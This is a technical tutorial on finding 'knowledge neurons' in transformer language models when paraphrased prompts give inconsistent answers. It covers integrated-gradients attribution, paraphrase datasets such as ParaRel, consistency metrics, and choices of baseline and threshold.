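# Locating knowledge neurons when a model answers paraphrased prompts inconsistently

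## What knowledge neurons are and why the wording of the prompt matters

A knowledge neuron is a single unit in a language model that researchers have identified as helping the model state a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and a method for finding these units. The method is to give the model a sentence with the answer missing, score every unit by how much it contributes to the right answer, and keep the few that score highest. Asking for the same fact in different words often produces a different set of units.

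### Facts, prompts and feed-forward layers

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). To test whether a model knows the fact, they turn the triple into a cloze prompt, a sentence with the object left blank ("The capital of Ireland is __"). If the model fills in "Dublin", they usually count the fact as known. This is a weak test of knowledge, but a computer can run it on thousands of facts. A template is the wording with a slot for the subject ("The capital of [X] is __"), so the same template works for every country. A second template for the same relation gives a paraphrase, a differently worded prompt for the same fact.

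The models in question are transformers, stacks of near-identical blocks. Each block has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position by itself. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the account of them on which the search for knowledge neurons rests. Leaving out bias terms, the layer computes

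FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is a list of numbers that represents the text at one position, K and V are matrices of learned weights, and f is a simple non-linear function. Each row of K is a "key". The layer compares x with every key by taking their inner product, which is large when the input resembles the pattern that the key matches. Passing the result through f gives one number per key, mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ). Each row of V is a "value", a vector that pushes the model's prediction towards some words and away from others. The layer's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its number:

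m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The first matrix matches patterns, and the second writes to the output. A neuron is one term of this sum, made up of a key, its value, and the number mᵢ, which is the neuron's activation. The formula is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates it with the bias terms restored.

Geva and colleagues checked this interpretation on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled 160 keys, retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, a key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers,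 the next word a value ranked highest matched the word that followed the key's strongest trigger in up to 3.5% of cases. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it leaves most values without an obvious single word to promote.

Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, which amounts to hundreds at once. In at least about 68% of their examples, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it. The key-value picture explains how a neuron can contribute to an answer, but it doesn't guarantee that a handful of neurons together account for the answer.

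### The proposal and the assumption beneath it

Dai and colleagues hypothesised that feed-forward layers store facts and that a few neurons express each one. They tested this on BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. For each prompt, they used integrated gradients to give every neuron an attribution score, which estimates how much the neuron contributes to the probability of the correct answer. This method adds up gradients while the neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value.

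Filtering left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin) had two, neuron 2141 in layer 9 and neuron 1122 in layer 10. Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Pairs of facts shared 1.23 neurons on average if they had the same relation and almost none (0.09) if they didn't.

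In the same paper, Dai and colleagues tried to change facts by rewriting the values attached to these neurons. They subtracted the vector for the old answer from each value and added eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited randomly chosen neurons in the same way.

These results show that the neurons influence the answer. The name "knowledge neurons" suggests that they also store the fact, but the results don't establish this. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) describes the storage claim as ambitious and based on a finding about fairly shallow input patterns. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, also notes that a gradient measures a neuron's local influence but does not establish that the model needs the neuron,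 because later layers can offset its contribution.

Dai and colleagues expected any single prompt to identify both neurons that express the fact and neurons that respond to the prompt's grammar or vocabulary. To filter out the second group, they ran several paraphrases and kept only the neurons identified in a large fraction of them. This method assumes that all prompts for a fact share the neurons that express it, and that sufficiently varied prompts do not share the others. They started with a threshold of 70% and adjusted it for each relation until facts had between two and five neurons on average.

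The assumption that the same neurons store a fact however the prompt is worded is both a claim about how models work and the rule for choosing which neurons to keep. Because the rule discards neurons that change with the wording, any neurons that remain will be stable across wordings, so their stability is not evidence for the claim. The small size of the final set is not much of a discovery either, since the researchers tuned the filter to produce it. Evidence for the claim has to come from the suppression and amplification tests, and from comparing the neurons that each paraphrase yields before filtering.

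### What goes wrong with a single prompt

Some later work dropped the paraphrases. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that express a fact whatever the language of the prompt. They wrote one prompt per language for each fact, found the neurons for each prompt, and kept only those that appeared for every language.

A year later, a largely overlapping team described a weakness in this design, which Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) called "High Uncertainty in Localization Results" in *One Mind, Many Tongues*. The earlier study used one prompt per fact and language. Language models often answer equivalent prompts differently, so the neurons found will also vary with the prompt, and an intersection of sets that each depend on one arbitrary wording is highly uncertain. Intersecting the sets compounds the problem, because a neuron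 missed in one language only because of the phrasing is excluded from the final set. Fewer neurons remain with each added language. Cao and colleagues instead use several paraphrases in each language and favour neurons whose scores are both high and steady.

Models often answer equivalent prompts differently. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) measured answer consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer to paraphrases of one question. For example, "Homeland premiered on __" and "Homeland originally aired on __" should both be completed with the same television network. BERT-base gave the same answer to both prompts in 58.5% of such pairs and BERT-large in 61.1%, even though the models could choose only among plausible answers for the relation.

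Newer models also answer paraphrased questions inconsistently. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-4.1, on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. In the worst case, 47% of the paraphrase sets produced conflicting answers. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, so a benchmark score would have hidden most of this inconsistency. The questions required free-form answers, so the figures are hard to compare with those for BERT. The study did not examine neurons.

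The inference from different answers to different neurons is the weaker part of the argument. Dai and colleagues use integrated gradients to score each neuron's contribution to the *correct* answer, regardless of the model's output. If the correct answer is "Dublin" and the model outputs "Cork", the method still scores every neuron for "Dublin". Those scores may or may not resemble the ones from a prompt that the model answers correctly, and finding out requires comparing them directly.

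### Three things that can vary

It helps to keep apart three quantities that discussions of "inconsistency" tend to run together.

- **The answer** is the word that the model puts in the blank. It either matches across two paraphrases or it doesn't.
- **The attribution scores** are a list of numbers for each prompt, one per neuron, 36,864 of them in BERT-base. They change at least slightly with almost any change of wording.
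- **The neuron set** is what remains of that list after a threshold: the neurons whose scores are high enough to count.

Because of the threshold, a modest change in the scores can greatly change the set of selected neurons. Dai and colleagues set the threshold at one fifth of the highest score on the prompt. Suppose four neurons score 0.10, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03 on one prompt. The threshold is 0.02, so all four pass. If the first neuron scores 0.30 on a paraphrase and the other three scores stay the same, the threshold rises to 0.06 and only the first neuron passes. But if every score doubles, the threshold doubles too and the set stays the same.

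Two wordings of a prompt can also produce the same answer through different neurons, as in an illustrative example from *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) where both wordings lead to "Beijing". The paper's plots of real activations show that the overlap in neurons varies between facts. Two prompts about the office held by Suleiman I activate much the same neurons, while two prompts about the office held by Christoph Ahlhaus, a German mayor, activate different ones.

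A model can have more than one route to the same answer. In their 2023 study of multilingual models, Chen and colleagues describe facts for which suppressing either of two groups of neurons does little harm, but suppressing both greatly lowers the answer's probability. Since either group is enough by itself, one wording might well favour the first and another wording the second. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) similarly reports that groups of neurons sufficient for an answer need not be unique, and that alternatives are more common when the model is unsure. If this also holds for cloze prompts, neurons will be hardest to locate for the facts on which a model wavers.

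*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports the reverse case, in which the same neurons score highly for different answers. Balogh applied Dai and colleagues' scoring method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 prompts with answers as unrelated as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au", and listed the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt. Eight neurons made the list on 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, so they are not specific to any one answer. Zeroing the listed neurons *raised* the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points.

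This result comes from one layer of one small model, and the prompts concern different facts, so it isn't direct evidence about paraphrases. It is also in tension with Dai and colleagues' finding that neurons for different relations barely overlap in BERT, and Balogh leaves open whether the BERT neurons are of the same general-purpose kind. But it does expose a gap in filtering by paraphrase, because a neuron that scores highly on every prompt will pass any test for neurons shared among paraphrases of one fact. Agreement between paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is specific to that fact until someone has checked that prompts for other facts select different neurons.

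### Who needs a stable result, and how to get one

People who edit or erase facts by altering neurons need to find the right neurons for every wording of a prompt, and so do auditors checking whether an erased fact is gone. Chen and colleagues erased facts from Llama 3 8B using the neurons found with one prompt. For facts whose neuron sets agreed poorly across wordings, erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 for success on that prompt but 0.04 on its paraphrases. For facts whose sets agreed better, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses the same method of scoring neurons to choose which ones to strengthen to reduce social bias.

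The whole job runs in this order:

1. Collect several paraphrases for each fact, set some aside as held-out paraphrases for later testing, and record the model's answer to every prompt.
2. Score every neuron on each of the remaining prompts with integrated gradients.
3. Decide what to do with the prompts that the model answers wrongly: drop them, keep them or analyse them separately.
4. Apply the threshold and measure set agreement, which is how far the neuron sets from different paraphrases overlap.
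5. Combine the scores from all the paraphrases into one ranking of neurons for the fact.
6. Estimate how much that ranking would change with a different sample of paraphrases.
7. Suppress and amplify the selected neurons while the model answers the held-out paraphrases, and compare the effect with that of other neurons and on other facts.
8. Work out what any remaining disagreement means: noise in the method, a model that does not have the fact, or a fact that the model reaches by several routes.

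## Assembling paraphrases and recording the model's answers

Dai and colleagues took their paraphrases from ParaRel, a collection that experts wrote and corrected by hand. Cao and colleagues generated theirs with a language model. The choice affects how many prompts each fact has and how sure a researcher can be that those prompts all mean the same thing.

### The two main collections

To build ParaRel, Elazar and colleagues started with LAMA, an older set of cloze prompts with one template per relation. They added the correct templates from a larger, automatically generated collection. Then they searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and turned these into templates. Finally, they wrote more templates themselves. Two further experts corrected the result and discarded any template they could not agree on, which left 328 templates for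 38 relations, with between 2 and 20 per relation. As a check, graduate students judged 156 pairs of filled-in templates and agreed in 95.5% of cases that they were paraphrases.

Dai and colleagues dropped the relations with fewer than four templates, leaving 34 relations and 27,738 facts. They report an average of 8.63 templates per relation, but this is the average for all 38 original relations (328 / 38). The average for the 34 they kept must be higher, about 9.3. Their 253,448 prompts average 9.1 per fact.

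To build their dataset, RML-LAMA, Cao and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus an existing English template, a rewording of it and a translation, and asked for further rewordings in the target language. When a result was poor, they explained what was wrong and had the model try again. The dataset covers 7,849 facts from eight relations in seven languages. The number of prompts per language ranges from 20,432 in Hungarian (2.6 per fact) to 31,669 in English (4.0 per fact).

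Some paraphrases have to be held out for testing, and few remain. Setting aside just one per fact leaves about eight in ParaRel, three in RML-LAMA's English prompts and fewer than two in its Hungarian prompts.

### Checking that the prompts ask the same question

To illustrate their procedure, Cao and colleagues pair "[X] was born in [Y]" with "[X] is originally from [Y]". *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) had already used the same pair as an example of two templates for one relation. For most people the answers coincide. But someone born in Lyon who grew up in Marseille may well be "originally from" Marseille, and a model that names both cities has then answered two different questions correctly. There is no reason to expect the same neurons for both. (The illustration also gives "[X] syntyi [Y]" as the French template, although "syntyi" is Finnish.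 The slip may affect only the article, but it is a reason to have a speaker of each language read a sample of the prompts.)

ParaRel has similar weaknesses, because Elazar and colleagues deliberately accepted "quasi-paraphrases", which need not be strictly logically equivalent. One of their templates for place of birth is "[X] is native to [Y]". For Adriaan Pauw, who was born in Amsterdam, BERT-large completed "was born in" with "Amsterdam" but "is native to" with "Madagascar". This may be because "is native to" more often describes plants and animals.

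More recent studies of paraphrased questions use stricter checks. The annotators for *Hallucination-R1* (2026) accepted a paraphrase only if it did not add, remove or change any key entity, relation or condition, or the intent that determines the answer. At least three people judged each pair and the majority decided. Faghih and colleagues automated most of the work:

1. GPT-4.1-mini writes the paraphrases.
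2. A filter removes those that share 80% or more of their words with the original, since near-copies test very little.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether each remaining paraphrase asks for exactly the same information.
4. A separate model, trained to recognise when one text follows from another, checks that the original implies the paraphrase and the paraphrase implies the original.

The separate model matters because GPT-4.1-mini would otherwise be checking its own output. Human annotators then looked at about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92–98% were equivalent, depending on the dataset. So even a careful pipeline lets a few bad paraphrases through, and one in a set is enough to create a conflict.

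A paraphrase can also give the answer away. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested for this by comparing the probability of the correct answer given the paraphrase with its probability given the original question. The average difference was close to zero, so their paraphrases did not supply hints.

For cloze prompts, these checks are best run on complete sentences, one fact at a time, because templates such as "born in" and "originally from" look fine on their own and cause problems only with particular people.

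### Screening out false inconsistency

Even when the prompts are equivalent, a scoring rule can wrongly count answers as inconsistent, most often because the question has several right answers. For example, BERT-large completed three prompts about Albania's neighbours with Greece, Turkey and Kosovo, and both Greece and Kosovo are correct. Elazar and colleagues therefore measured consistency only on the 31 relations that should have one answer per subject, and treated the other seven separately. Dai and colleagues instead filtered relations by number of templates, so at least three of the 34 they kept allow several answers.

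The label "one answer per subject" also needs checking against the data. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, found both Sony and Nintendo listed as the maker of the SNES-CD, a games console. For the official-language relation, 280 of 900 entries repeated a subject. They removed that relation and all other repeated subjects, which cut the data from 23,097 triples to 21,830. Overlapping answers are harder to remove. The list of birthplaces contains both Glasgow and Scotland, and a program that compares strings will count them as contradictory. A researcher can merge such answers by hand or leave the relation out.

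Answers of more than one token cause a different problem. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. BERT fills one blank with one token, so it cannot produce a two-token answer, however the prompt is worded. Elazar and colleagues kept only objects that are a single token in every model they tested, which left 26,813 triples. However, this removes rarer names from the data, because they tend to span several tokens.

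The position of the blank matters for GPT-2 and Llama because they are causal models, which predict each token from the text before it. BERT is a masked model and uses the text on both sides of the blank. Dai and colleagues' templates include "[Y] and its product [X]" and "[X] was a [Y]-language work". A causal model would have to predict the manufacturer in the first template before the product appears, and the language in the second before the text shows that a language is needed. Its answers would therefore vary for reasons unrelated to the fact.

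One solution is to score whole sentences. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, write out one complete statement for each candidate answer and take the statement that the model finds most likely. For a causal model, the score is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens, each given the tokens before it:

log P(x) = Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

For a masked model, *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) hides one token at a time and adds up the log-probabilities. It also hides any later tokens in the same word, so that the model cannot guess the start of a word from its ending.

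Scoring whole sentences shows which answer a model prefers, but it is less suited to locating neurons. The attribution score is based on the probability of one answer at one blank, and a whole-sentence score would also include neurons' contributions to predicting the other words. It is simpler to keep only single-token answers and, for causal models, only templates that end with the blank.

Awkward wording lowers consistency too. Hagström and colleagues compared prompts with and without several such defects. The table gives the share of prompt pairs that received the same answer.

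| Feature of the prompts | Example | BERT-base: with / without | LLaMA 65B: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping answer options | Glasgow, Scotland | 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.74 |
| One template of the pair is unidiomatic | "died at Edinburgh" | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| The answer does not fit the grammar | "named after Sun" | 0.39 / 0.58 | 0.43 / 0.68 |
| The subject contains the answer | Nokia N9, made by Nokia | 0.79 / 0.50 | 0.86 / 0.76 |

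The figures for overlapping options compare different relations, so part of that gap may have other causes. The last row shows false *consistency*. A model can copy "Nokia" from the prompt without having stored anything about the phone, and neurons that help it copy may look like knowledge neurons. Such facts should also be removed, or at least put in a separate group.

### Measuring answer consistency

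Answer consistency is the share of prompt pairs that receive the same answer. A fact with n prompts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose a model completes four prompts about Ireland's capital with Dublin, Dublin, Dublin and Cork. Of the six pairs, the three among the Dublin prompts agree and the three that involve Cork do not, so the one different answer lowers consistency to 3/6, or 50%. Four answers of "Cork" would score 100%, because the measure ignores correctness.

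Other studies use the word differently, and the resulting figures can't be converted into one another. Faghih and colleagues report a mismatch rate, or how often the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer across all wordings. In the Dublin example, there is a mismatch only if the original prompt produced "Cork". On factual questions they also compare grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted) instead of the answers themselves, so "Cork" and "Galway" count as agreeing. *RoParQ* (2025) bases its measure on the standard deviation of a model's accuracy over three versions of a question.

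### How consistent models are

BERT-large had the highest consistency on ParaRel in 2021, at 61.1%, and ALBERT-base, a compact relative of BERT, had the lowest, at 49.8%. Consistency varied widely between relations, and BERT-large scored 92% on "capital of" but 44% on "owned by". It was also more consistent on facts that it got right with at least one template (65.2%) than on the rest (48.1%). It got 48.1% of facts right with the original LAMA template, but only 29.5% with every template. Choosing facts by a single prompt therefore includes many that the model will get wrong when the prompt is paraphrased.

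In 2023, Hagström and colleagues repeated the test on their cleaned version of ParaRel. BERT-base scored 0.58, and LLaMA scored 0.67 with 7 billion parameters and only slightly higher, 0.71, with 65 billion.

The figures from Faghih and colleagues date from July 2026, and all 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. The four benchmarks were SimpleQA and TruthfulQA for facts, and GSM8K and MATH-500 for mathematics. The mismatch rate was highest, above 23%, for two small models, Qwen 3 0.6B on MATH-500 and Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, the majority answers from Qwen 3 1.7B were exactly as accurate overall as its original ones, because gains and losses cancelled out. GPT-4.1 had a mismatch rate of 14% on SimpleQA and 3% on GSM8K.

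Llama 3 8B is the most relevant of them because researchers have searched it for knowledge neurons. Its mismatch rate was 16% on SimpleQA and 17% on TruthfulQA. But the model answered only about 3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so more than half of the mismatches on that dataset must be switches between a wrong answer and no answer. Those switches provide little evidence about facts that the model gets right only some of the time.

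Disagreement between paraphrases also helps estimate how likely an answer is to be right. Kissling and colleagues asked models for each fact with five templates and compared ways of making this estimate. The best one added up the model's confidence on the templates that gave the chosen answer and divided by five, so templates that gave a different answer counted as zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the Brier score, a measure of error in such estimates, from 0.130 with one template to 0.076.

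### The effect of syntax

Elazar and colleagues separated the effects of grammar and vocabulary by comparing pairs of templates that differ only in syntax. BERT-large gave the same answer in 67.5% of these pairs. When the grammatical link between subject and object was also the same, leaving only changes such as tense or word order, the figure was 78.7%, so even light rewording changed about one answer in five.

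They also looked at BERT-large's last-layer representation of the blank. Prompts about capitals clustered mostly by template and much less by country, although this is one of the relations on which the model is most consistent. Wording can therefore strongly affect a model's representation of a prompt without changing its answer.

*Dissecting Paraphrases* (Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) varied syntax more systematically, using about 34 million prompts to test BERT, RoBERTa and Luke. It added the same kind of information either as a clause ("Paris is the capital of __, which is a country") or as a phrase set beside the noun ("Paris is the capital of the country __"). On the Wikipedia-based part of the data, BERT answered 36.5% correctly with the clause and 26.3% with the phrase. The gaps for the other two models were 8 and 11 points. With clauses, the models also recalled facts more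 consistently and had lower uncertainty on the facts they could recall.

These prompts add information, so by the *Hallucination-R1* rule they are not paraphrases of the plain question, and mixing them into a set would confuse two effects. But the result is still a reason to vary syntax deliberately. If every paraphrase has the same grammar, filtering by paraphrase can't remove neurons that respond to that grammar. ParaRel averages 4.7 distinct syntactic forms per relation.

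### How many paraphrases to collect, and what to record

The best evidence on how many paraphrases to use comes from Kim and colleagues, who reported tests with 30 paraphrases per question in October 2026. They sorted the questions a model gets wrong into those it answers correctly on at least one paraphrase, those on which it only ever fails or expresses doubt, and those on which it is confidently wrong every time. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed well with those from the full 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

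Adding paraphrases can only move a question towards the label "at least one variant answered correctly", so small sets overstate how many facts a model lacks. ParaRel has nine prompts per fact, which is close to ten, but RML-LAMA has only two to four. These labels describe whole questions, though, and a stable ranking of thousands of neurons may need a different number of paraphrases.

The exact text of every prompt is worth saving, including spaces, because a label of "known" depends on the prompt and the method as well as the model. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) examined six methods for deciding whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. They found that typos, extra spaces and reordered options all changed the results.

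For each prompt, the record needs the model's top answer and the probability and rank of the correct answer. Here is how it might look for the Dublin example, with invented numbers:

| Prompt | Top answer | Probability of "Dublin" | Rank of "Dublin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Ireland is __ | Dublin | 0.61 | 1 |
| Ireland's capital is __ | Dublin | 0.47 | 1 |
| The capital city of Ireland is __ | Dublin | 0.22 | 1 |
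| The city that is Ireland's capital is __ | Cork | 0.24 | 2 |

The consistency score uses the top answer. Attribution divides the probability among the neurons, so the probability should be computed over the model's full vocabulary, even if the consistency score uses a restricted list of candidates. The rank distinguishes near misses from prompts where the correct answer is far down the list. In the last two rows, "Dublin" has almost the same probability, but a researcher who recorded only the top answers would see one right answer and one wrong one.

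## Scoring neurons for a single prompt with integrated gradients

After recording the prompts and the model's answers, the next step is to score every neuron on every prompt. Integrated gradients scores a neuron by measuring how the answer's probability responds to the neuron's activation. The activation alone is a poor score because an active neuron may be pushing the prediction towards words unrelated to the answer. When Dai and colleagues compared the two methods, silencing the neurons picked by integrated gradients lowered the correct answer's probability by 29% on average, against only 1.5% for those picked by activation. With activation, facts from different relations also shared 1.92 of their roughly four neurons, so nearly half of each selection was not specific to the fact.

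### The formula

For neuron i in layer l, Dai and colleagues define the attribution score as

Attr(wᵢ⁽ˡ⁾) = w̄ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ · ∫₀¹ [∂Pₓ(α w̄ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾) / ∂wᵢ⁽ˡ⁾] dα

- x is the prompt, such as "The capital of Ireland is __".
- wᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the neuron's activation, treated as a number that the researcher can set. With a bar, w̄ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the value it actually takes on this prompt.
- Pₓ(v) is the probability of the correct answer, "Dublin", when the researcher sets the activation to v.
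- ∂Pₓ/∂wᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the gradient, the rate at which that probability changes as the activation changes.
- α runs from 0 to 1, which takes the activation from zero to its actual value.

The score is therefore the average gradient along the way, multiplied by the distance travelled.

A single gradient, taken at the actual activation, would take less compute but can be misleading when the model is confident. Suppose the probability of "Dublin" follows the curve 1/(1 + e^(−10α)), which starts at 0.5, climbs steeply and levels off just below 1. The neuron has raised the probability by 0.5, but the activation multiplied by the final gradient is only 0.0005 because the curve is almost flat by then. Averaging the gradient over the whole path includes the steep part of the curve, where most of the increase happens.

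A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly, so Dai and colleagues replace it with a sum over m = 20 equal steps:

Attr(wᵢ⁽ˡ⁾) ≈ (w̄ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ / m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂Pₓ((k/m) w̄ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾) / ∂wᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

The threshold of 0.2 times the prompt's highest score, taken over all layers, then gives the neuron set.

### What a score means

Suppose that only one neuron moves from zero to its actual value. The rest of its layer and all earlier layers keep their normal values, and later layers respond as usual. The answer's probability then depends on a single number. Dropping the indices, the chain rule gives

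d/dα P(α w̄) = w̄ · P′(α w̄)

The right-hand side is what the score integrates from 0 to 1, so

Attr = P(w̄) − P(0)

A neuron's score is the answer's probability minus the answer's probability when that neuron is set to zero. If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.61 normally and 0.49 with the neuron set to zero, the neuron scores 0.12.

A neuron's integrated gradients score can be computed without gradients by silencing the neuron, running the model again and subtracting the answer's new probability from its original one. The score can't exceed the original probability, so every neuron scores low on a prompt where the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Silencing a single neuron on the same prompt doesn't test its score, because it only repeats the measurement.

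The result is different if all the neurons in a layer move together. Each neuron's score is then

Attrᵢ = w̄ᵢ · ∫₀¹ [∂P(α w̄₁, α w̄₂, …) / ∂wᵢ] dα

and the chain rule now applies only to the total:

Σᵢ Attrᵢ = P(w̄₁, w̄₂, …) − P(0, 0, …)

The scores of all the neurons in a layer add up to the answer's probability minus its probability with the whole layer set to zero. Each neuron's score is a share of that total, and the share depends on the other neurons' activations along the integration path.

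A toy layer with two neurons shows how much this matters. Their activations, a and b, both equal 1 on the prompt.

| How the answer depends on the neurons | Scores when each moves alone | Scores when both move together |
|---|---|---|
| Either neuron is enough: P = a + b − ab | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both neurons are necessary: P = ab | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Scaling one neuron at a time misses both neurons in the first case, because each compensates for the other. Scaling them together finds both, but gives the same scores in the two cases. This matters for facts that a model can retrieve in more than one way. Scaling a whole layer at once can reveal a backup neuron in that layer, but scaling one layer at a time misses a backup in another layer.

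The formula in Dai and colleagues' paper scales one neuron at a time, but their reported running time suggests that they scaled whole layers. Scoring a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds on V100 graphics processors. Scaling each of BERT-base's 36,864 neurons separately, with 20 steps and nine prompts, would take about 6.6 million gradients, or half a million per second. Scaling each of the 12 layers as a whole takes 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 gradients, or about 160 per second, which is plausible for that hardware. The published scores are therefore almost certainly each neuron's share of its layer's total, not the effect of silencing that neuron.

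Anyone who reuses a program to compute these scores can check which version it computes with two tests. The first silences the top-scoring neuron and compares the fall in probability with that neuron's score. The second silences the whole layer and compares the fall with the sum of the layer's scores.

### Choosing the baseline

Zero is a natural place to start the path because, in the key-value picture, a neuron at zero adds nothing to the layer's output. Researchers also suppress neurons by setting them to zero. But zero isn't necessarily neutral. Cao and colleagues object that a neuron with zero activation still carries information. If a neuron is active on almost any text, setting it to zero gives later layers an input they rarely receive. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, warn similarly about setting activations to zero when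 testing a set of neurons.

The alternative is to take the baseline from the neuron's activation on a different sentence. Cao and colleagues build on sequential integrated gradients, a method for scoring the words of a sentence that moves one word at a time from a baseline to its actual value and holds the others fixed. AMIG, the method from Chen and colleagues' 2023 study of multilingual models, also uses sentences with one token replaced. Cao and colleagues call their version sequential adapted integrated gradients, or SAIG:

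1. For each token in the prompt, make a baseline sentence in which a special token replaces it. This is the mask token for models like BERT and the end-of-sequence token for models like GPT.
2. Run the model on each baseline sentence to get the baseline values.
3. For each baseline, compute the integrated-gradients score from the baseline value to the neuron's actual activation.
4. Add up the neuron's scores over all the baseline sentences.
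5. Divide the result by the sum of the results for all neurons in the same layer.

The second step is ambiguous because Cao and colleagues describe the baselines as sentence embeddings, which are long lists of numbers, but a neuron needs a single starting value. Each neuron presumably starts from its own activation on the baseline sentence.

On that reading, a neuron whose activation stays the same whichever token is replaced scores zero, because its activation equals its baseline. With a zero baseline, the same neuron could score highly. SAIG thus favours neurons that react to the words of the prompt, which seems closer to the purpose of searching for knowledge neurons. However, it gives every token equal weight, so a neuron that reacts to "is" can score as highly as one that reacts to "Ireland".

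A more targeted baseline changes only the part of the prompt that matters. Arora and colleagues studied whether a model matches verbs to singular or plural subjects, and took the baseline for "The parents" from "The parent". For a prompt about the capital of Ireland, the baseline would come from "The capital of France is __". The scores would then reflect the difference between Ireland and France, and neurons that help to name any capital should mostly score near zero. However, the result depends on the country chosen for comparison.

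SAIG's last step, which divides each score by its layer's sum, can give misleading scores. Some neurons raise the answer's probability and others lower it, so a layer's sum can be close to zero even if its individual scores are large. Suppose a layer has three neurons that score 0.05, 0.03 and −0.07. The sum is 0.01, and division turns the scores into 5, 3 and −7. If a paraphrase changes only the third score, to −0.09, the sum becomes −0.01 and the scores become −5, −3 and 9. This small change reverses every sign, and the neuron that most lowers the right answer's probability now ranks first.

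Dividing within each layer also makes every layer's scores add up to 1. A layer that barely affects the answer then has the same total as one that largely determines it, so a threshold applied to the whole model can select neurons from either layer just as easily. Dividing each score by the sum of the absolute values of the scores across all layers would avoid both problems.

Cao and colleagues report that the neurons they find affect the answer more than those AMIG finds. But their method also differs from AMIG in how it combines prompts and languages, and their ablation study removes only those parts, so it provides no separate evidence that SAIG's baselines or normalisation help.

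### Steps, token position and threshold

Dai and colleagues use 20 steps, Arora and colleagues use 10, and a 2026 study of circuits discussed below uses 200. In the earlier example, where the neuron raises the probability by 0.5, the sum is 0.375 with 10 steps, 0.44 with 20 and 0.494 with 200. These sums are too low because the formula takes the gradient at the end of each step and so misses the steep beginning of the curve. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step gives 0.500 with 20 steps and requires no extra computation.

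Gradients for different neurons peak at different points on the path, so their scores can be off by different proportions, which can change their ranking. When a whole layer moves together, the sum rule says that the layer's scores should add up to the fall in probability from silencing the layer. If the two differ by more than a few per cent, the calculation needs more steps, or gradients evaluated at the midpoint of each step.

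A transformer computes each neuron's activation separately at every token, so a neuron's score depends on the token position used. Dai and colleagues score only the activations at the masked token, where BERT predicts the answer. An open-source replication, *knowledge neurons*, does the same for BERT and uses the last token of the prompt for GPT models. When a GPT model's answer has several tokens, the replication repeats the calculation for each one and averages the results.

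Scoring neurons only at the blank leaves out those that act at the subject. For example, a neuron may respond to the token "Ireland" and add information that attention later carries to the blank. This restriction may partly explain why Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons in the top layers, since by then the relevant information has had time to arrive. Arora and colleagues instead treat the same neuron at different positions as separate candidates. This covers the whole prompt, but it gives a prompt of eight tokens eight times as many candidates.

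The replication's example also uses a threshold of 0.3 times the highest score instead of 0.2. If the top three neurons by absolute size score 0.10, −0.08 and 0.025, a threshold of 0.2 keeps the first and third, while 0.3 keeps only the first. Both discard the second, because a threshold on signed scores removes every neuron that works against the answer. Ranking by absolute value, as many studies of circuits do, would place that neuron second.

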